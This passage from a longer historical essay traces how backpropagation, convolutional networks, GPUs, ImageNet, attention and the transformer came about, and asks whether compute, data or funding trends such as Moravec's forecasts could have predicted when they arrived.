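At about the same time, in 2006, Nvidia announced CUDA, software that let people program its GPUs for purposes other than graphics. Researchers had already run small neural networks on GPUs in 2004 and convolutional ones in 2006, but CUDA made this much easier. In 2009 Hinton's group used it to train a speech-recognition network, and the results surprised Hinton. He told a conference that everyone there should buy Nvidia's cards. Nvidia refused when he then asked for a free one.

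In 2010 Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Schmidhuber's laboratory used a much plainer method. They trained an ordinary network with several hidden layers on a GPU, using standard backpropagation without pretraining or convolution. They slightly distorted the training images on each pass so that it rarely trained on exactly the same image twice. The network achieved a record low error rate of 0.35% on MNIST, a standard test of handwritten digit recognition.

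This result is the best evidence on what the revival required. Cireşan's network was deep and learned without pretraining, so pretraining was not technically necessary, at least for digits. Schmidhuber also notes that most contest-winning networks up to 2014 did not use it. The training signal shrank on its way to the early layers but did not disappear, so those layers still learned given enough passes through the data, which GPUs made practical. Units with a slope of exactly 1 for any positive input, which became popular around 2011, reduced the problem further.

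Pretraining may still have mattered because, for several years, it gave researchers a respectable reason to work on deep networks. Hinton's 2009 speech network used it. Without it, fewer people might have been training deep networks when GPUs made the simpler method practical. Nobody can measure that effect, but Cireşan's laboratory had been working on neural networks throughout and probably didn't need the encouragement.

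Anyone listing the period's major advances in 2009 would have put layer-by-layer pretraining near the top. Within a few years most computer vision researchers had stopped using it, and a form of pretraining that trains the whole network at once later became central to language models. Most lists of advances now omit layer-by-layer pretraining, as they do the "bag of features" image systems.

The case for GPUs is stronger, though it depends on who was using them. Schmidhuber puts the speed-up at a factor of 50 or more, and Understanding AI puts it at hundreds for the chips Hinton's students used in 2012. The students' training run took five to six days. It would have taken about nine months at 50 times slower and about three years at 200 times slower, which is too slow for students who need to try many versions. GPUs were therefore close to necessary for a small university group. A large company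 could afford to use many ordinary processors instead, as Google researchers did in 2012 when they trained a very large network on 16,000 processor cores.

Although no advance in image recognition technically depended on speech recognition, the speech work gave Hinton's group practice with GPUs. It also showed that deep networks could beat established methods on a practical problem, three years before they did so on photographs.

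### Convolution from 1980 to 1989

In a fully connected network, a digit that moves a few pixels to the left reaches different weights, so the network has to learn it again in each position. Kunihiko Fukushima solved this in 1979 and 1980 with the neocognitron. He took the idea from David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who had found that some cells in a cat's visual cortex respond to an edge at a particular angle, and others keep responding when the edge shifts slightly. In Fukushima's network, one kind of layer slides the same filter across the whole image, and a second kind responds if the filter's pattern appears anywhere in a small neighbourhood. The network alternates the two kinds several times.

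Fukushima's network had almost the same layout as the networks that won contests thirty years later. The main difference is that he didn't train it by backpropagation. He set some connections by hand and let others adjust through local rules that used no labels, so the early layers couldn't learn which features would help the network give the right answer.

In 1989, LeCun's group used backpropagation to train every layer of a convolutional network to read digits from US postcodes. The training set had 7,291 images, each 16 pixels square. After three days of training on a workstation, the network misread 5% of the 2,007 digits in the test set.

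The prerequisites view fits this case well. The design existed by 1980, the training method became widely known in 1986, and by 1989 LeCun had combined them. At least one other group had done something similar. In 1987 Alexander Waibel and colleagues trained a speech network that applied the same weights at each moment in time. LeCun was unusually well placed, since he had invented his own version of backpropagation and spent a year working with Hinton. But the combination was obvious to anybody who knew both parts, and someone else would probably have made it soon.

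### Karpathy's experiment with the 1989 network

In 2022 the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy rebuilt LeCun's network to see how far 33 years of research could improve it. The original images seem to be lost, so he used the same number of randomly chosen digits from MNIST, shrunk to the same size. His copy trained in about 90 seconds on a laptop and made 82 errors on the test set, compared with 102 for LeCun's.

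He then added later methods one at a time, keeping the network the same size. First he replaced the error formula with cross-entropy, which treats the outputs as probabilities of the ten digits. He switched to AdamW, a version of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. Next he trained on copies of the images shifted by up to one pixel. Finally he added dropout, which switches off random units during training so that the network doesn't depend too heavily on any one of them, and replaced the smooth units with the kind with a slope of 1.

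| Version of the network | Training images | Errors on 2,007 test digits |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt 1989 network | 7,291 | 82 |
| With cross-entropy | 7,291 | 87 |
| And AdamW | 7,291 | 72 |
| And shifted images | 7,291 | 43 |
| And dropout with new units | 7,291 | 32 |
| 1989 methods, more data | 50,000 | 54 |
| All later methods, more data | 50,000 | 24 |

On this problem, later methods from three decades of research removed about 60% of the errors without new data or a larger network. Training on seven times as much data with the old methods removed about a third. Combining the later methods with the additional data removed more errors than either did alone.

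The small differences in the table mean little, because chance alone could move a count of around 80 errors by about nine. Cross-entropy, for example, may not have made the network worse. Karpathy also judged every change on the same test digits, which probably makes the final result look slightly better than it is. He knew in advance which methods had survived 33 years of testing, while a researcher in 1989 would have had to find them among many that failed.

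The largest single gain came from shifting the images by a pixel, which required more training but no mathematics that LeCun lacked. Karpathy raised the number of passes over the data from 23 to 60 for that step and to 80 for the last one, so the full set of improvements would have lengthened the original three-day run to almost twelve days. Compute limited progress more than the length of one run suggests, because it also restricted how many ideas researchers could test. In the three days that LeCun's group needed for a single run, Karpathy's laptop could have completed nearly 2,900. A researcher who can try that many variations will find good ideas that a researcher with two runs a week will miss.

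Karpathy also tried changes that didn't help. One was a miniature transformer for images, which had about as many weights as LeCun's network but couldn't match the convolutional design. He noted that many important later methods, such as shortcut connections that let signals skip layers, matter mainly in much larger networks. These improvements are scale-dependent, meaning their benefit grows with the amount of compute. LeCun's group could have tested a transformer fairly in 1989 and rejected it. Karpathy concluded that without a bigger computer he would eventually have run out of ways to improve the 1989 system.

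### ImageNet and AlexNet

Much larger networks needed much more data. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Princeton, began collecting it in 2007, without neural networks in mind. She had read an estimate that people recognise about 30,000 kinds of object, and wanted a dataset on that scale. Her previous dataset had 9,000 images in 101 categories. A mentor told her she had taken the idea too far, and many colleagues doubted that the algorithms of the time would benefit from so many images.

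The doubts about feasibility were well founded. Li and her student Jia Deng calculated that undergraduates would need more than 18 years to choose and label the images. The project became possible when Li learned of Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people around the world do small tasks for pay, which cut the time to two years. The project's last prerequisite was thus an online labour market that nobody had built for AI research. The finished dataset, ImageNet, had 14 million images in nearly 22,000 categories, with three people checking each image.

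In 2009 a conference accepted Li's paper as a poster rather than a talk. To attract interest, she started an annual competition with 1,000 categories and about 1.4 million images. Support vector machines won in 2010 and 2011, and the 2011 winner barely improved on the 2010 winner. Someone extrapolating from those two years would have forecast another small gain.

Meanwhile, Schmidhuber's laboratory had combined convolution, backpropagation and GPUs. In 2011 Cireşan's convolutional networks won several contests, including one on recognising traffic signs, where they made about half as many errors as people. Schmidhuber counts this as the first superhuman result in visual pattern recognition. He has an interest in saying so, but the contest's organisers tested the networks on images the entrants had not seen. The result didn't persuade most computer vision researchers, perhaps because recognising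 a traffic sign in the middle of a small picture is far easier than telling apart a thousand kinds of object in ordinary photographs.

In 2012 two of Hinton's students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a convolutional network in Li's competition. The entry, later called AlexNet, ran on two Nvidia GTX 580 graphics cards, which were sold for computer games. Each system could make five guesses per image, and the contest counted an error if all five were wrong. AlexNet's error rate was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. AlexNet's result came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, but a single network, with an error rate of about 18%, would also have won easily.

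LeCun was in the audience when Krizhevsky presented the result, and stood up to call it a turning point in the history of computer vision. AlexNet's design was largely LeCun's own. Understanding AI finds few differences in structure between AlexNet and LeCun's networks of the 1990s. His 1998 network had seven layers and 60,000 weights, while AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million. AlexNet also used dropout, the newer units and shifted images, and Karpathy's experiment suggests that such changes help considerably. But judged by what the field went on to build, the major advance was the convolutional network, and AlexNet showed convincingly that it worked at scale.

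The distinction affects how surprising the 2012 advance should seem. Forecasters waiting for a new idea would have missed it, since the idea behind it was more than twenty years old, and so would those who followed image recognition scores. The people with the best chance of predicting it were those who had noticed Cireşan's results in 2010 and 2011 and knew that a dataset a hundred times larger was publicly available.

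### The dates, and the people who kept going

| Method | First described | Convincing demonstration | Wide adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1960–62 in control theory, 1970 in general form, 1974–81 for neural networks | 1986 | Late 1980s in neural network research, after 2012 across AI |
| Layer-by-layer pretraining | 1987–91 | 2006 | 2006–12, then mostly dropped in computer vision |
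| Convolutional networks | 1979–80, with backpropagation by 1989 | About 1990 for digits, 2012 for photographs | 2012–14 |

Which prerequisite came last depends on the date one is trying to explain. For describing backpropagation in neural networks, it was the control engineers' method, which was complete by about 1962. Werbos followed roughly ten years later and Rumelhart roughly twenty. The convolutional network of 1989 needed a well-known way to train hidden layers, and it came three years after one was available. For AlexNet, the dataset came out in 2009 and the graphics card in late 2010, so the wait was about two years. Pretraining is harder to judge. Its parts existed by the late 1980s, and the long gap before 2006 probably had more to do with slow computers and how few people were still interested in deep networks.

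The waits got shorter, but three or four cases can't establish a trend. More cautiously, the wait may have depended on how many capable people were working on the problem. In 1965 hardly anybody who was trying to train hidden layers knew control theory. In 2011 at least two laboratories had convolutional networks running on GPUs, and an annual contest gave them a precise target. If Krizhevsky and Sutskever had not entered, Cireşan's group had everything it needed to do so in 2012 or 2013. A result like AlexNet's would therefore probably have come a year or two later without them.

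That estimate depends on the work of the very few people who had kept neural networks going until then. Hinton told University of Edinburgh interviewers that he had worked on neural networks since 1972, though for a long time they didn't work very well. LeCun left the field for six years and came back. Li finished ImageNet against advice, and in 2008 Nvidia's share price fell by 70% while the company spent heavily on a product with few users. If two or three of these people had given up in about 2000, it might have taken several more years for anyone to combine the same hardware and data.

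Persistence is a poor basis for forecasts, however, because it is easy to recognise only after it pays off. A reader of Understanding AI's article argued that the sceptics had been right, since the separate components didn't work until somebody combined them. A sensible funder could have agreed on the evidence available in 2005. Hinton was just as persistent about Boltzmann machines, which he still called "a great idea that never worked that well". In 1984 he would have bet on them over backpropagation, despite knowing both methods as well as anyone.

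## Attention and the transformer, 1991 to 2017

After AlexNet, more researchers began to train large networks on GPUs, and some turned to translation. In 2014 groups at Google and the Université de Montréal built networks that translated whole sentences. A recurrent network called the encoder read the source sentence and passed its final internal state to a second recurrent network, the decoder, which wrote the translation one word at a time. This state was a vector, or list of numbers (a thousand of them in the Montreal design), and it had to hold everything the decoder needed, whether the sentence had five words or fifty.

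Translation was worst for long sentences. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) gives the example of an English sentence about a doctor's right to admit patients "based on his status as a health care worker". The network translated the first half of the sentence well, but turned this phrase into the French for "based on his state of health".

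### A weighted average

Their solution was to keep a separate vector for every source word and let the decoder consult all of them each time it wrote a word. Call the vector for source word j h_j. Before writing word i of the translation, a small scoring network compares the decoder's current state with each h_j and produces a score, e_ij. The model turns the scores into weights and averages the vectors:

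weight_ij = exp(e_ij) / (exp(e_i1) + exp(e_i2) + ... + exp(e_in))

c_i = weight_i1 × h_1 + weight_i2 × h_2 + ... + weight_in × h_n

Here exp(x) means e to the power x, and n is the number of source words. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so c_i is a weighted average. The decoder uses c_i to choose the next word.

One of their test sentences contained "European Economic Area", which is "zone économique européenne" in French, with the words in reverse order. Suppose the scores for the first French word are 0, 0 and 2.08. Their exponentials are 1, 1 and 8, so the weights are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8:

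c_1 = 0.1 × h_European + 0.1 × h_Economic + 0.8 × h_Area

These scores are invented, but the trained network did match "zone" with "Area" and then matched the other two words in reverse order. Nobody had labelled which words corresponded. A slight change in any score changes the average slightly, so backpropagation can train the scoring network along with the rest of the system. Choosing a single word instead would have blocked the error signal, as the sharp thresholds in 1960s networks did.

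On a test of English-to-French translation, attention raised the score from 17.8 to 26.8 on BLEU, which measures how closely the wording matches human translations on a scale up to 100. A network with attention trained only on sentences of up to 30 words scored higher than the older design without it trained on sentences of up to 50. An established system built from phrase tables scored 33.3. On sentences without rare words, however, a network with attention that trained for longer scored slightly higher than that system.

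### The intern's letter

In December 2024 Andrej Karpathy published a letter in which Dzmitry Bahdanau described how he came up with attention. Bahdanau was an intern in Yoshua Bengio's laboratory and doubted that one vector could hold a sentence. His first design had two cursors, one moving through the source sentence and the other through its translation, but he couldn't build it in the five weeks he had left. He then tried moving the cursors in step, which worked to some extent but didn't satisfy him. Finally he let the decoder learn where in the source sentence to look, and this worked on the first try. He connected the idea with translation exercises he had done at school.

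About six weeks after the Montreal paper, Alex Graves and colleagues published the Neural Turing Machine, a network that reads from and writes to a separate memory. Bahdanau recognised its reading mechanism as the same idea, though Graves had reached it for a different purpose. Jason Weston's group published its memory networks at about the same time. Bahdanau thinks attention was a nearly obvious idea that became practical once GPUs were fast enough, and that someone would soon have found it even if none of these people had worked on neural networks.

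Inventors rarely play down their own inventions, which makes his account more credible. But he was writing years later, when attention was widely used, and people often find an idea obvious once they know it works.

His claim about hardware is easier to check. The main Montreal model trained for 111 hours on one graphics card. An ordinary processor of the time, cautiously assumed to be fifty times slower, would have taken about seven and a half months, and Bahdanau could not have tried several designs in five weeks. He also benefited from software. Gundersen notes that Bengio's group had trained its 2003 language model without automatic differentiation libraries, which work out the gradients for the programmer. By 2014 the Montreal laboratory had Theano, a library of this kind.

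But GPUs alone don't explain why attention came in 2014 rather than 2012. Researchers also had to run into the problem it solved. Bahdanau and colleagues describe neural translation systems of this kind as only months old, though they also cite a small precursor from 1997. On that reading, attention appeared in the same year as its last prerequisite.

The near-simultaneous discoveries are weaker evidence than they seem. The Montreal paper credits Graves with a similar mechanism, which he used in 2013 to generate handwriting. It could only move forwards through the text, so it could not handle the reversed word order in the example above, but it already computed weights for a set of positions. Bahdanau's group and Graves's group were therefore both building on Graves's earlier work. Weston's first memory networks chose the highest-scoring memory instead of averaging, and needed labels showing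 which memory was relevant. A version that used averaging and was trained without those labels came in 2015.

### The 1991 precursor

Jürgen Schmidhuber dates the idea much earlier. In 1991 he described a network that programs the weights of a second network as it reads a sequence. For each element, it generates two vectors, now usually called a key (k) and a value (v), and adds their combination to the second network's weights. When the second network later receives a query vector, q, its output is

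(q · k_1) × v_1 + (q · k_2) × v_2 + ... + (q · k_n) × v_n

The dot product q · k multiplies the matching numbers in two vectors and adds the results. It is large when the vectors point in similar directions, so the output consists mostly of values whose keys resemble the query. This calculation is attention without the exponential and the division. In 2021 Schmidhuber and two colleagues showed that his 1991 system is mathematically equivalent to a linear transformer, a simplified kind of transformer.

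The equivalence holds, but the 1991 system lacks the exponential, which makes attention favour the best match much more strongly. Scores of 1, 1 and 3 give weights in the ratio 1:1:3 without the exponential and about 1:1:7 with it. The 1991 system also adds everything into one fixed-size grid of weights. If the keys have 64 numbers, the grid can hold at most 64 associations without interference, whereas attention keeps every vector and can look up any of them exactly. The advantage of the fixed grid is that processing each new element takes the same amount of computation, however long the sequence is.

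Like Linnainmaa's thesis on backpropagation, the 1991 paper contained most of the mathematics, but the people who later made the method useful worked it out independently. Computers of the time could have run only small demonstrations. If the advance is dated to this first description, a convincing demonstration came 23 years later, which fits Bahdanau's view that hardware was holding attention back.

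### Removing recurrence

Bahdanau's design still used recurrent networks to read the input and write the output, and most researchers accepted this. According to *Attention Mechanism in Neural Networks* (2022), researchers after 2015 mostly modified attention or applied it to new tasks until the transformer appeared in 2017.

The transformer lets every word in a sentence consult every other word in the same sentence, which researchers call self-attention. Each word's vector produces a query, a key and a value through learned weights. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, stack the vectors for all the words into three tables of numbers, Q, K and V, and compute

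Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QK^T / √d) V

QK^T contains the dot product of every query with every key, and d is how many numbers each key has. Softmax is the same exponential-and-division step as in Bahdanau's formula. A three-word phrase has nine scores, and each word receives its own weighted average of the three values.

Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing too large. If the numbers in the queries and keys are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has a standard deviation of √d, or 8 when d is 64. Two words with scores of 8 and 0 would get weights of about 0.9997 and 0.0003, and with weights that extreme the gradient is close to zero. After the division, the scores are 1 and 0 and the weights are 0.73 and 0.27.

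Self-attention also predated the transformer. "Attention Is All You Need" (2017) cites several groups that had used it for reading comprehension and summarisation. In 2016 Jakob Uszkoreit, one of the paper's eight authors, had worked on a model that used attention without a recurrent network to judge how two sentences were related. The paper claimed that the transformer was the first model to turn one sequence into another using only self-attention to represent both, without recurrence or convolution.

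"Attention Is All You Need" added several parts to make this work. The model ran eight sets of queries, keys and values, called heads, side by side so that it could gather different kinds of information for each word at once. It added a pattern of numbers to each word's vector to mark the word's position, because attention by itself takes no account of word order. A small ordinary network followed each attention step. Shortcut connections and layer normalisation, which keeps the signals at a steady size, came from recent work elsewhere.

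The experiments in "Attention Is All You Need" suggest that no single addition was decisive. The model scored 0.9 BLEU lower with one attention head instead of eight, and 1.2 lower without dropout. Replacing the fixed position encoding with a learned one made almost no difference. Llion Jones, another co-author, recalled at a panel reported by NVIDIA that the team had been removing parts of the model to see how much worse it would get, and were surprised to find that it got better.

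### Why it suited GPUs

Recurrent networks process a sentence one step at a time. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out that backpropagation must go back through the same steps in sequence, so training time grows in proportion to the length of the text. Most of the calculations that a GPU could otherwise run in parallel must therefore run one after another, whereas self-attention handles every position in a layer at the same time.

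Noam Shazeer, who helped design the transformer, gave another reason in an interview in The Batch's *AI Transformed*. Current chips do arithmetic much faster than they move data. When a recurrent network multiplies one vector by a table of weights, the chip spends 99% of the time reading the weights from memory. Processing a whole sequence at once lets the chip use the weights many times each time it reads them.

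Self-attention also needed less arithmetic for sentences of normal length. For n words and vectors of d numbers, a self-attention layer needs roughly n² × d operations, and a recurrent layer needs roughly n × d². With 50 words and vectors of 512 numbers, that is about 1.3 million operations for self-attention and 13 million for the recurrent layer. The two are equal at 512 words, and at 5,120 words self-attention needs ten times as many operations. The disadvantage on long texts hardly mattered in 2017, because translation systems worked on single sentences.

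The parallel processing applies only to training, when the correct translation is already known and the model can predict every word of it at once, with later words hidden from each prediction. When translating a new sentence, the model still writes one word at a time.

### The 2017 results

Vaswani and colleagues trained two sizes of transformer on one machine with eight GPUs, the smaller for 12 hours and the larger for three and a half days. They estimated the compute by multiplying the training time by the number of chips and an assumed speed for each chip. For the larger model, this is

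302,400 seconds × 8 chips × 9.5 × 10^12 FLOP per second = 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP

The largest training runs of 2026 use more than four million times as much.

| Model | BLEU, English to German | BLEU, English to French | Training compute, German (FLOP) | Training compute, French (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's recurrent network with attention | 24.6 | 39.9 | 2.3 × 10^19 | 1.4 × 10^20 |
| Facebook's convolutional network | 25.2 | 40.5 | 9.6 × 10^18 | 1.5 × 10^20 |
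| Google's mixture of experts | 26.0 | 40.6 | 2.0 × 10^19 | 1.2 × 10^20 |
| Smaller transformer | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10^18 | 3.3 × 10^18 |
| Larger transformer | 28.4 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10^19 | 2.3 × 10^19 |

In German, the smaller transformer beat Facebook's network by about two points with a third of the compute. It scored lower than all three rivals in French, though they had used around 40 times as much compute. The paper by Vaswani and colleagues gives the larger model's French score as 41.8 in the abstract but 41.0 in the text. Only the higher figure beats the best earlier combination of several networks, which scored 41.3. The conference's record of the paper gives lower scores for a smaller model, 27.5 in German and 41.1 in French. That German score was still more than a point above the previous best.

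A forecaster could not have judged from the scores alone how much the transformer would matter. A gain of two BLEU points was good but not on the scale of AlexNet's victory. Uszkoreit (2017) announced the design for Google in *Transformer* and called it particularly well suited to language understanding. *Attention Is All You Need* proposed extending it to images, audio and video. Yet Shazeer told The Batch that he was pleasantly surprised by one of its most important uses, which was training a model once at great expense and then adapting it cheaply to many tasks.

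### Lunches and a corridor

In his 2024 account in *Wired*, Steven Levy gives chance a large part in the transformer's development. Many colleagues were sceptical of Uszkoreit's proposal to replace recurrence with self-attention, as was his father, a well-known computational linguist. Over lunch in 2016, Uszkoreit talked with Illia Polosukhin, who needed a faster way for Google's search engine to answer questions, and the two began to recruit others. Their model soon matched the best recurrent networks but did not beat them. Then Shazeer, who wasn't on the project, happened to overhear some of the team talking as he walked down a corridor. He joined and rewrote much of the code, and the results improved sharply.

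Shazeer told The Batch a similar story. He was frustrated with recurrent networks, heard colleagues in the hallway talking about replacing them with attention, and replied "Heck yeah!" The paper's contribution note credits him with scaled dot-product attention, multi-head attention and the method for representing positions. Jones said in a talk on TED Talks Daily that the project grew out of lunch conversations and whiteboard scribbles, with no pressure from management to work on anything in particular.

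It's hard to say how much depended on the chance meeting in the corridor. If the smaller model's German translation score had fallen by 0.9 points, as it did in the experiments with a single attention head, it would have been about 26.4, still just ahead of the best earlier single network. But that estimate leaves out the rest of Shazeer's work on the model, and a team that had only matched recurrent networks might have given up or published a modest result that few people read. Shazeer worked on language models at the same company and already disliked recurrent networks for hardware reasons. A large laboratory has many people like him, so some meeting of this kind was fairly likely, even though this particular one was lucky.

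### Whether the transformer was due

A well-funded laboratory could have afforded the computing needed to develop the transformer about three years before anyone did. At the chip speeds that Vaswani and colleagues assumed, eight K40 cards, which Nvidia released in 2013, would have trained the smaller transformer in about 31 hours and the larger in nine days. Google researchers trained a translation network on eight GPUs in 2014. The project would have been slower and more expensive on the older cards, which had less memory, because the team tried many variants before settling on a design.

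Some of the missing pieces were ideas. Shortcut connections in the form the transformer uses date from the end of 2015, and layer normalisation from July 2016. If a deep stack of attention layers could not be trained well without both, the last prerequisite arrived less than a year before the transformer. But this is a guess, because engineers might have found another way to stabilise the training.

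Other researchers were also looking for a replacement for recurrence. In 2016, a group at Google's sister company DeepMind released ByteNet, built from convolutional layers, which can process every position at once, as the transformer does. Łukasz Kaiser, who later co-wrote the transformer paper, had worked on another parallel design. In May 2017, about five weeks before the transformer paper, Facebook researchers published a convolutional translation model. By the middle of 2016, a forecaster could reasonably have predicted that a parallel network would soon overtake recurrent ones at translation, and the Facebook result would have confirmed the forecast before the transformer was published.

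It would have been much harder to predict that the winning model would consist of attention. Facebook's model used attention to link the two languages and convolution within each. If each convolutional layer covers five neighbouring words, each layer adds at most four places to the distance over which words can be connected. Connecting two words 40 places apart therefore takes ten layers, while self-attention connects them in one. This gave the transformer a modest advantage on single sentences, but it became far more valuable when researchers later trained models on long documents.

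Several groups built fast parallel translators, so the discovery was a multiple if it is described that way. If it is described as a network that relies on attention throughout, it was a singleton, because only the transformer fits. The classification of the integrated circuit also depends on how the invention is described. The better description for a forecaster depends on whether convolutional networks could have supported the language models that followed.

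### What later rivals have shown

According to NVIDIA, Shazeer thinks recurrent networks might have been enough. He compared them to the steam engine and said the industrial revolution could have happened on steam, "but it would just have been a pain". His claim can't be tested directly, but companies have recently tested large models that use much less attention.

Most of these are hybrids, which replace the attention in some layers with a newer kind of recurrent layer that can be trained in parallel. In October 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi Linear, a model with 48 billion weights and three such layers for every layer of full attention. Moonshot reported that it scored better than a full-attention model trained in the same way, and generated text up to six times as fast after a million-token input (a token is a word or part of one). Alibaba's Qwen3-Next used the same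 three-to-one ratio. MiniMax, another Chinese company, used full attention in only one layer in eight in its first large model of 2025, but returned to full attention in every layer for its M2 model that October, because it had found hybrids weaker at complex multi-step reasoning.

The companies made these measurements themselves, and the results don't fully agree. But even the most successful hybrids keep some full attention, presumably because a memory of fixed size loses details that may matter later. The hybrids suggest that attention was hard to do without, and that removing recurrence completely was partly a choice that suited the hardware of 2017. The recurrent layers in Kimi Linear and Qwen3-Next also build on the work that Schmidhuber's group did in 2021 to revive his 1991 system. A method that looked like a historical curiosity in 2017 became useful once inputs grew so long that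 the n² growth in attention's computation was a problem. Researchers still disagree about the transformer's future, and some have made a public bet on it.

Hybrids are imperfect evidence about an alternative history, because their designers had years of experience with transformers and an existing design to beat. According to VentureBeat, Jones said in an October 2025 talk that the transformer is so powerful and flexible that it has stopped people from looking for something better. He also described researchers just before 2017 endlessly adjusting recurrent networks, work that soon seemed irrelevant, and asked how much of it they would have done if they had known what was coming.

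### How much later each would have come

Without Bahdanau, attention would probably have been delayed by a few months. Graves's equivalent mechanism came six weeks later, but he demonstrated it on small tasks such as copying and sorting lists. Someone would still have had to try it on translation. At least two well-equipped groups were working on neural translation and knew that it failed on long sentences. Without Graves and Weston as well, a delay of about a year seems more likely. Graves's absence would have mattered more than the six-week gap suggests, because his handwriting paper came before both discoveries.

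The range of plausible delays is wider for the transformer. Nobody else is known to have been about to publish the same design, so there is no second date to compare. Several groups were using self-attention, and at least two others wanted to remove recurrence, which suggests a short delay. But a good convolutional model was already available, and it might have met much of the demand and reduced attention to a minor component for years. If, after mid-2017, there was a 40% chance each year that somebody else would build a network of this kind and show that it beat the alternatives, the median delay would be about 16 months, with a 22% chance of more than three years. The 40% is a judgement, and at 20% a year the median would be about three years.

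Such a delay would have held back later language models by less than its full length, because chips would have kept improving in the meantime and developers could have trained larger transformers as soon as the design was available. Jones's description of the field in 2025 implies that delays might now be shorter for some advances and longer for others. He said that anyone doing standard AI research should assume that three or four other groups are doing something very similar. He thought few of them feel free to spend time on the kind of speculative idea that he and his colleagues had discussed over lunch.

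## Could the dates have been forecast from compute, data or funding?

Estimates of how long the field would have waited for attention or the transformer rely on hindsight. A backtest is stricter because it applies a forecasting method to the past using only what people knew at the time. Someone in 1990 or 2005 could have plotted the price of computing, listed the available datasets and added up research budgets. If prerequisites set the dates of major advances, at least one of these measures should have indicated roughly the right year.

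### Moravec's dates

The roboticist Hans Moravec published forecasts of this kind for decades. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalls trying to get a computer to see in stereo in the early 1970s and finding it hopelessly slow. His adviser John McCarthy, a founder of AI, thought existing computers were fast enough for human-level intelligence and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly put at "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins".

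Moravec set out to calculate how much computing power a brain-like machine would need, and when somebody could afford it. His answers changed considerably.

| Written | Operations per second needed | Budget | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | A few billion dollars, as for the Apollo programme | About 1984 |
| End of the 1970s | 10^12 | A supercomputer, with effort like that of the weapons laboratories | About 2000 |
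| Mid-1980s, for his 1988 book *Mind Children* | 10^13 | $10,000 | 2020 to 2030 |
| 1998 | 10^14 | $1,000 | Before 2030 |

He was not always consistent. His 1978 essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* still claimed that engineers could close the millionfold gap in ten years.

The last estimate starts from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, reckons that it detects edges and motion at a million points, ten times a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes

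1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10^9 instructions per second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large, which gives 10^14 instructions per second. That is 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second), the usual unit of computer speed at the time.

The expected date slipped by more than 40 years, mostly because Moravec assumed a much smaller budget. Between 1974 and 1998 his compute threshold rose a hundredfold, and the price of computing must halve 6.6 times to offset that. Over the same period he went from expecting a government to pay, say, $3 billion for the machine to expecting a household to pay $1,000, which requires another 21.5 halvings.

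His dates were good forecasts of hardware. Experimental supercomputers passed 10^12 operations per second before 2000. The two gaming cards that trained AlexNet, the convolutional network that won the 2012 image-recognition contest, sustained about that rate and cost around $1,000. On that basis, $10,000 would have bought enough computing power to reach his 1988 threshold by the end of 2010, ten years before his earliest date. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a 2022 gaming card that sold for about $1,600, can do roughly 80 trillion operations per second at its peak, so $1,000 then bought about half the computing power of his 1998 threshold. These comparisons make the forecasts look a little better than they were, because he was forecasting general-purpose computers and graphics cards do a narrower range of work.

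The forecasts of intelligence did much worse. The supercomputers of 2000 did not think like people, and no robot yet has a person's general competence, though the deadline Moravec set for that in 1998 has not passed. Moravec could reply that nobody tried to make those supercomputers think like people, as he had predicted. Even so, their arrival on time confirms only the price trend.

His threshold was also the computing speed needed to run a trained mind, but training a modern AI system takes far more computation than running it. He partly anticipated this in 1998, when he suggested that "big computers at the factory", perhaps with 1,000 times the power of a robot's own computer, would learn from large training sets and that manufacturers would copy the results into every robot. Companies now train and distribute models in much this way. A factory computer of that size would do about 3 ×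 10^24 operations in a year. By early 2026, the largest training runs had probably used more than 30 times as many.

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) used a similar method with several estimates of the brain's processing power and argued that superhuman AI would come within the first third of the 21st century. A forecast with such a wide window can be right even if its threshold is wrong, but it gives little information about any particular decade.

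### Thirty years at one MIPS

Moravec's best evidence that hardware sets the pace of AI research comes from a period when AI researchers' hardware didn't improve. By his account, general computer power grew 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, while the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS. In the 1990s, the power available to AI programs began to double every year, and it reached 500 MIPS by 1998. Programs that read text, recognised speech and drove vans across the country followed within a few years.

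Computer chess, which escaped the freeze, strengthens Moravec's case. Companies lent chess programmers their fastest machines for the publicity, and chess programs improved steadily from the 1950s until IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. Moravec attributes the improvement to a handful of good ideas, but above all to a ten-million-fold increase in the number of moves the machines could explore.

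Even so, a 1965 forecast of AI progress based on the price of computing would have been badly wrong for the next 25 years. As prices fell, laboratories bought cheaper computers rather than faster ones. A 1-MIPS machine cost $100,000 in the early 1980s, $10,000 by the middle of the decade and $1,000 in 1990. Moravec mainly blames tight budgets, but also habit and a lingering opinion that the early machines should have been fast enough. McCarthy's view of what AI still needed may therefore have helped to delay it. If researchers don't believe that a prerequisite matters, they won't buy it, so its price is a poor guide to when they will have it.

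In an exchange with Hans Moravec, the economist Robin Hanson raised the related difficulty of whether progress depended on the median researcher's computer or on the largest one available to anybody in AI (Hanson and Moravec 1998). If the median mattered, he pointed out, a funder could speed up the field by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing everyone else.

AlexNet suggests that affordable computing mattered more than the biggest machines in that case. By Moravec's figures, several supercomputers of the early 2000s were already ten times as fast as the two gaming cards that trained AlexNet. They made no difference to image recognition, because a graduate student with an unfashionable idea could not get months of time on one. The biggest machines matter more for today's largest language models, so a forecaster has to know which kind of advance to expect before choosing which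 of the two trends to use.

### When AlexNet became affordable

AlexNet makes a convenient test because its hardware is known. Training took about 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP over five to six days, so the cards sustained

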